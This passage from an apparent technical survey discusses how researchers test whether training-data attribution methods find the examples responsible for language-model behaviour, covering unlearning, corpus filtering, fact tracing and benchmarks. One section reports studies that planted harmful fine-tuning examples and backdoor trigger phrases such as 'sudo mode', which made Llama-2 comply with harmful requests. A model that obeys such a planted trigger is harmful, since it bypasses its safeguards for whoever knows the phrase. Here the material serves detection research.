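Only SocialIQA gives a clear positive result. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the highest-scored documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. Matlin and colleagues describe the evidence as "partial causal validation" and say it supports claims about regions of the corpus, not about single documents. In an August 2026 revision, they report that the selective effect also holds in two other open 7-billion-parameter models.

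The scores may not fully explain the mixed results. The researchers took the query gradients from the instruction-tuned version of OLMo3-7B but applied unlearning to the base model. They used the base model to keep the claim about pretraining data separate from the effects of later training, though documents that matter to one version may matter less to the other.

Unlearning a document also differs from never having trained on it. In the five-number model, retraining without the number 20 moves the guess from 8 to 5, where the query loss is zero. Suppose a researcher instead raises the loss on 20 in four steps of size 0.1. The guess moves to 6.8, 5.5, 4.0 and 2.4, and the query loss goes from 9 to 3.2, 0.2, 0.9 and 6.6. The result is close to retraining after two steps but far from it after four. Training on the remaining data at the same time would limit how far the guess moves, but the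 result would still depend on when the unlearning stopped. Matlin and colleagues used a stopping rule based on randomised text, which makes runs comparable but doesn't show that they end where retraining would.

Like the tail-patch test, unlearning follows gradients from the final weights, so it shares an assumption with the scores it is supposed to check. Its advantage is that it measures a larger change and the effect of that change on actual accuracy. The whole project, including scoring and unlearning, took about 37,000 processor-hours, roughly a fifth of the estimate for training OLMo3-7B once.

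### What a test should report

These substitutes change different things by different amounts, so their results are hard to compare. Readers can judge how far a result applies if the evaluator reports the following:

1. **The size of the intervention**, as a number of examples or tokens and as a share of the data. The additive part of GRASP ranked subsets the wrong way round at one size and the right way round at others. For unlearning, the report should also say how far the loss on the forgotten documents rose.

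2. **The starting checkpoint**, the stage of training and which weights could change. A test that starts after pretraining can't credit pretraining data. The evaluator should also say whether the candidate texts were in the training data at all.

3. **The seeds**, including how many there were and whether the compared runs shared them. *LoRIF* (2026) shows how much a careful check of single removals can take. Its researchers picked 50 of 1,024 training sequences at random before calculating any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained one model on everything and 50 models that each lacked one sequence, with the same initial weights and data order. That made 2,550 runs.

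4. **The controls**, starting with a model retrained on the full data. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), a model retrained with a new seed answers only about 86 per cent of the factual questions that researchers had selected using the original model. Comparing an altered model with the original would count the missing 14 points as damage from removal, although deleting every document marked as stating the facts cost only 9 points. Other useful controls are random documents on the same topic and of the same length, a keyword search, and a removal that keeps the mixture of the remaining data the same.

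5. **The error in units of loss**, as well as the rank correlation, which ignores the size of the predictions. The evaluator should also give the error from predicting no change at all, for comparison. For methods such as TrackStar, whose scores are not in units of loss, the evaluator can fit a conversion factor on some interventions and measure the error on others.

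## Training data in which the responsible examples are known

Evaluators can avoid most retraining by arranging the data so that they know in advance which examples are responsible for a model's output. They plant examples in the training set, label the ones that state a fact, or filter out everything with some property. A good attribution method should rank the responsible examples highest. Testing it takes one trained model and a list of those examples.

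The list of responsible examples may be wrong, because a sentence that states a fact isn't necessarily the one that taught it to the model. Some evaluators check the list by training a second model without those examples and seeing whether the behaviour disappears, while others assume the list is correct. The retraining check tests the examples only as a group, so it can't show which of them mattered or how large any one example's influence score should be.

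### Splitting a corpus by grammar and by fact

Sindlinger and colleagues retrain to check the cause. For each property, such as a point of English grammar, their test has four steps.

1. Train a GPT-2-type model on a full corpus.
2. Train another from the same initial weights on the corpus without the sentences that have the property.
3. Keep the test queries that only the full model gets right.
4. Score 5 million or so training sentences for each of these queries, and count how many of the ten highest-ranked have the property. The average share is the precision in the top ten.

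The training sets for grammar ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The models had 125 million parameters for up to 1.3 billion tokens and 356 million above that. The queries were pairs of sentences that differ only in the property, and a model is right if it finds the grammatical sentence more probable:

- **Existential "there"**: "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- **Negative polarity items**, words that usually need a negation or a question: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
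- **Wh-islands**, which concern word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?"
- **Reflexives**: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".

For facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the model had to pick the right answer from an average of about 32 candidates, in each of three wordings. Sindlinger and colleagues tested only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences. They removed every sentence that mentions both entities, and every sentence that mentions only one if that entity is fairly rare. They did this for the 5.6-billion-token corpus and for 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

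### What changed without the data

The table shows the results for the largest models. Guessing would get half of the grammar queries right and almost none of the facts.

| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Queries only the full model got right | Queries only the filtered model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 1 |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 1 |
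| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 49 |
| Reflexives | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 103 |
| Facts, 5.6-billion-token corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 30 |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 158 |

Without the relevant sentences, the models did no better than chance on reflexives and wh-islands and barely better on negative polarity items. Performance on existential "there" fell much less, possibly because the filter missed some sentences. In a hand-checked sample, it removed 78 per cent of the sentences it should have. The filter for wh-islands removed only 62 per cent, and 38 per cent of the sentences it did remove should have been kept.

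Filtering lowered factual accuracy by only 3.7 and 3.2 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the full model got 659 of the facts right, and the filtered model still got 398 of those right. Either the filter missed some mentions, or the model could infer the answers from other text, for example by favouring common answers or using related facts.

The last column of the table shows that some of the queries the test keeps may be there by chance. The two models saw their data in different orders, so some answers would have changed even with nothing removed, about equally often in each direction. For Wikipedia facts, 158 answers changed in the direction that filtering can't easily explain, so up to 60 per cent of the 261 facts credited to the removed sentences could be chance changes. The same calculation gives 29 per cent for reflexives and about 1 per cent for existential "there". These estimates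 are too high if filtering itself improved some answers. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that it did, because removing "Warsaw" also removes a plausible wrong answer for the capital of the Czech Republic.

### What the scores recovered

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three methods: the cosine similarity of gradients, TrackStar, and K-FAC, which is EK-FAC without its correction of the individual curvatures. They scaled all gradients to the same length. They also subtracted each sentence's score for the wrong member of a pair from its score for the right one, to cancel out whatever the two members share. The table gives the precision in the top ten for the 5.6-billion-token model.

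| Property | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, the best precision was 35 per cent on the same corpus and 26 per cent on Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. Sentences that mention both entities of a fact make up a tiny fraction of the data, so even 26 per cent is far above chance. Precision was generally lower for properties with more chance changes among their queries, so some apparent failures may come from queries whose answers didn't depend on the removed sentences.

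BM25, the keyword search, had 100 per cent precision for reflexives because subtracting the scores for "herself" from those for "himself" amounts to searching for the word "himself", and every sentence with that word counts as correct. Similarly, 96 per cent of K-FAC's hits contained the same reflexive pronoun as the query.

Precision can be high even when the data made no overall difference. In the smallest model, filtering out reflexives raised accuracy from 58.1 to 61.7 per cent, yet precision for reflexives was much higher than in the largest model. Sentences with the right words evidently scored highly whether or not the model had learned the rule from them.

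BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts, but the subtraction put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting "Paris is in Germany" from "Paris is in France" leaves only the country names, so BM25 ranks any sentence about France as highly as one about Paris and France. It did substantially better when Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct sentence as the query.

A developer investigating a real output usually has no matching wrong sentence to subtract. Without one, K-FAC's rankings were about as good for existential "there", wh-islands and facts, but considerably worse for reflexives and negative polarity items.

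### Mistakes and indirect support

A retrieved sentence that lacks the property may be a mistake, or it may have helped the model in another way. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could teach a model that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Sindlinger and colleagues found that most of K-FAC's apparent mistakes for grammar had a connection of this kind to the query.

The results for facts are harder to interpret. In the Wikipedia model, 19 per cent of K-FAC's top-ranked sentences mentioned both entities and 66 per cent mentioned only one. Sentences that mention only Paris may make the model more likely to answer "Paris", which would help on some questions even if the model hadn't learned the fact. But 22 per cent of the top-ranked sentences had no main verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to scaling the gradients, which gives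 a lot of weight to a single name in a very short text. Such a sentence could rank highly without having had much effect.

Removing the indirect sentences and retraining would separate the two explanations. Dai, Zhou and colleagues did this and showed that indirect support for grammar is real. Sindlinger and colleagues did not run this test on the sentences they retrieved, and there is no comparable evidence for the facts they studied.

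They also used one type of model, fairly small models, and one seed for each training-set size. The single seed may matter less here than for scores of individual texts, because precision in the top ten depends only on the type of each text, and Lee and colleagues found that the types that ranked highly carried over between seeds.

### Tracing facts through fine-tuning

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, avoided retraining by fine-tuning an existing language model on sentences stating facts it had not already learned. They then tested whether attribution methods could find those sentences. Each query had 83 correct training examples on average, counting different versions of the same sentence. To save computation, they had the methods rank only a limited set of candidates, which always included the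 correct ones.

The researchers measured success by the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over all queries of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. If that sentence comes first, second and tenth for three queries, the result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or 0.53. On real facts, BM25 did better than both TracIn and comparing the model's internal representations, although it doesn't use the model.

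Comparing the model before and after fine-tuning shows that the fine-tuning data as a whole taught it the right answer, but not that the labelled sentences did. Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence saying he was born in Honolulu, which their labels would usually miss. The model may also have almost known a fact before fine-tuning, in which case the labelled sentences taught it very little. The queries come from templates that share words with the labelled sentences, which helps BM25.

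They therefore built a second data set from invented entities with names such as "entity-4", which also appears as "IV-entity". The model can't have been trained on these facts before or inferred them from others, and the varying names make word matching harder. The attribution methods were much more competitive on this data.

Park and colleagues tested the labels for real facts by retraining. TRAK ranked the labelled sentences higher than TracIn did but lower than BM25 did. Yet when they fine-tuned the model again without the examples that TRAK selected, accuracy on the facts fell more than when they removed the labelled sentences. This suggests that some of the examples scored as mistakes on the benchmark were among the most important.

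Chang and colleagues similarly found that BM25 was better than TrackStar at retrieving passages that state a fact, but TrackStar did better in the tail-patch test.

### Mislabelled examples

Evaluators can also change the labels of some training examples at random and see whether an attribution method finds those examples. This test is easy to set up and resembles the real task of cleaning a data set. Bae and colleagues tested PBRF scores this way.

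A method can easily pass this test without predicting any example's effect on a query. In logistic regression, the length of an example's gradient is (1 − p) times the length of its feature vector, where p is the probability the model gives to the recorded label. Suppose two examples have feature vectors of equal length, and the model gives 0.98 to the correct label of one and 0.02 to the wrong label of the other. The mislabelled example's gradient is 49 times as long, so sorting by gradient length, or just by training loss, would find it.

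A network that has memorised its training data gives a high probability to wrong labels too, so this signal weakens. A method might then fail to find the errors even if it accurately predicts the effect of removing them. Finding the errors is still useful to someone cleaning data, but it is weak evidence that the scores would predict how a model responds to retraining.

### Harmful examples and hidden triggers

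In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 and Mistral with LoRA. They then ran three kinds of test to compare three gradient methods with a simple alternative, RepSim. RepSim ranks training examples by how similar the model's internal representations of them are to its representation of the query.

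One test mixed 20 harmful examples with harmless ones. Another used data sorted into classes, such as sentences that express the same emotion, so the most influential example should come from the query's class. The third planted backdoors, phrases such as "sudo mode" that make the model answer harmful requests, so an example with the query's phrase should rank first. The table shows how often each method ranked an expected example first for Llama-2. LiSSA and DataInf approximate the influence function, and the gradient product leaves out curvature.

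| Test | Gradient product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 of 40 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 of 250 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 7.3% | 97.7% |
| Same emotion | 26.7% | 27.2% | 33.2% | 88.5% |
| Same type of arithmetic | 98.0% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| One backdoor phrase | 72.0% | 72.0% | 73.0% | 100% |
| Five backdoor phrases | 42.6% | 42.6% | 26.0% | 100% |

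Comparing separately fine-tuned models confirms that the 20 harmful examples, as a group, made Llama-2 comply with harmful requests. It complied with 0.5 per cent of them after training on harmless data alone and with 90 per cent after training on the mixture. But if the examples can replace each other, accurate leave-one-out scores might be small for all 20.

That doesn't fully explain the poor result with 250 examples. Random ranking would put a harmful example first 8 per cent of the time, but two of the methods did so less than 0.5 per cent of the time, so they must have systematically ranked harmless examples higher. A few examples with very large gradients could cause this by ranking first for every query, as happened with long passages in Chang and colleagues' work.

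In the other two tests, Li and colleagues assume which training examples are responsible. Sentences about anger might be partly responsible for how the model classifies a sentence that expresses sadness, because they help it learn the boundary between the two emotions. In the test with five backdoor phrases, a training example counts as wrong if its phrase differs from the one in the prompt, although it also teaches the model to answer a harmful request.

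Li and colleagues checked the class results by fine-tuning new models on the examples that each method selected. On the emotion and grammar data, RepSim's selections produced more accurate models. This is evidence that RepSim chose better training data, but it doesn't show how the original model would have differed without those examples.

They give three reasons for the failures, starting with damping. They argue that if the Hessian has curvature in only a few directions, adding damping of λ makes its inverse close to multiplication by 1/λ, and the influence function becomes a gradient product. The nearly identical results for LiSSA and the gradient product fit this explanation. But the approximation fails in any direction where the curvature is much larger than λ. With a curvature of 10 and λ of 0.1, the damped inverse multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by about 0.1,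 not 10. The argument therefore holds only if little of the gradient lies in such directions.

Their next reason is that it is uncertain how far a model has converged during fine-tuning, which makes gradients unreliable. Finally, they argue that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful data moved Llama-2's parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but only the harmful data changed its safety. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an influence function also multiplies the parameter shift by the query gradient, so two shifts of the same length can have very different scores.

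### Stronger distractors in DATE-LM

*DATE-LM*, a benchmark by Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), makes similarity a less reliable guide. Its safety test hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version adds refusals, in which the user makes an unsafe request and the response declines it. The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if all the unsafe examples rank first and about 0.01 or less for a random ranking in the version without refusals. The table shows results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and for WildGuard, the harmful-text classifier, which uses no attribution.

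| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Representation similarity | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| Gradient similarity, lengths made equal | 0.686 | 0.510 |
| EK-FAC | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Gradient product | 0.550 | 0.302 |

Refusals lowered the scores of every method except the classifier. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the score for representation similarity fell from 0.989, an almost perfect ranking, to 0.585. The method had probably been matching the subject and style of unsafe requests. When a gradient method ranks a refusal near the top, this appears to be a real mistake rather than a sign that the refusal indirectly supported the unsafe answer, because learning to refuse should make such an answer less likely.

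Making the gradients equally long helped in every model, which supports the idea that gradient length caused some of the failures Li and colleagues found. The gradient-based estimates still did worse than those based on representation similarity.

The benchmark's fact-tracing test also makes word matching harder by replacing names in the supporting sentences with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The model then learns a false fact that it is unlikely to have picked up in pretraining. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, BM25 ranked 24 per cent of the supporting sentences in its top 50, compared with 55 per cent for representation similarity and 58 per cent for gradient similarity. Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution consistently beats the simpler methods on this test. For the 8-billion-parameter model, however, gradient similarity barely beat representation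 similarity, with 62.6 per cent against 62.5 per cent, and LESS found 49.1 per cent.

### Similarity and cause

A method can score best by picking similar examples and still be wrong about how training examples affected the model. Park and colleagues showed this with CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions by giving them similar representations. They trained on MS COCO and asked which training examples had taught the model to match a given picture with its caption. They removed the 400 examples that a method ranked highest, less than 0.5 per cent of the data, retrained the model ten times, and averaged the results.

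Retraining without the examples TRAK selected reduced the similarity between picture and caption by 0.36 on average over 100 pairs. Removing the 400 examples most similar to the pair reduced it by 0.11, and removing TracIn's selection had no significant effect. For one picture, the most similar training example had a negative TRAK score, meaning that TRAK predicted the match would improve without it. A test that counted similar examples as correct would have ranked representation similarity first.

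The ranking of the attribution methods also changes with the test. TrackStar was the best method for facts in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiments, but it came last of four in Quirke and colleagues' fixed-seed retraining test. These results don't contradict each other, because precision in the top ten depends on a few sentences at the top of the list, whereas the retraining test adds up the scores of all the removed examples. Scaling all gradients to the same length helps at the top of the list, but it discards information about how much each example changed the model, which is needed for the sums. The retraining test also concerned fine-tuning on ordinary text, not facts learned in pretraining.

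### When a known-answer test is enough

Jiao and colleagues argue that tests based on applications complement retraining, which doesn't directly measure how useful a method is. Once someone has trained and published a model, anyone can score a new method on the same data in a few hours or days, and repeat the test exactly. The planted labels identify the unsafe examples, so the test measures whether a method finds the examples a developer would want to delete. That developer can accept a method that finds them by similarity, provided it also works on data with realistic distractors.

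Retraining can confirm that deleting a group of examples worked. Jiao and colleagues removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most unsafe, trained again and got a safer model. This takes far fewer training runs than computing a linear datamodeling score, but it validates only the deletion of that group.

Their benchmark also tests the selection of training data. Nobody knows the right examples for this task, so they judged each selection by the accuracy of the resulting model. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on data selected for MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Three random selections gave accuracies between 59.4 and 60.9 per cent. Gradient similarity gave 58.4 and LESS 60.0, while a weighted form of representation similarity gave 62.4 and took about half as much computation.
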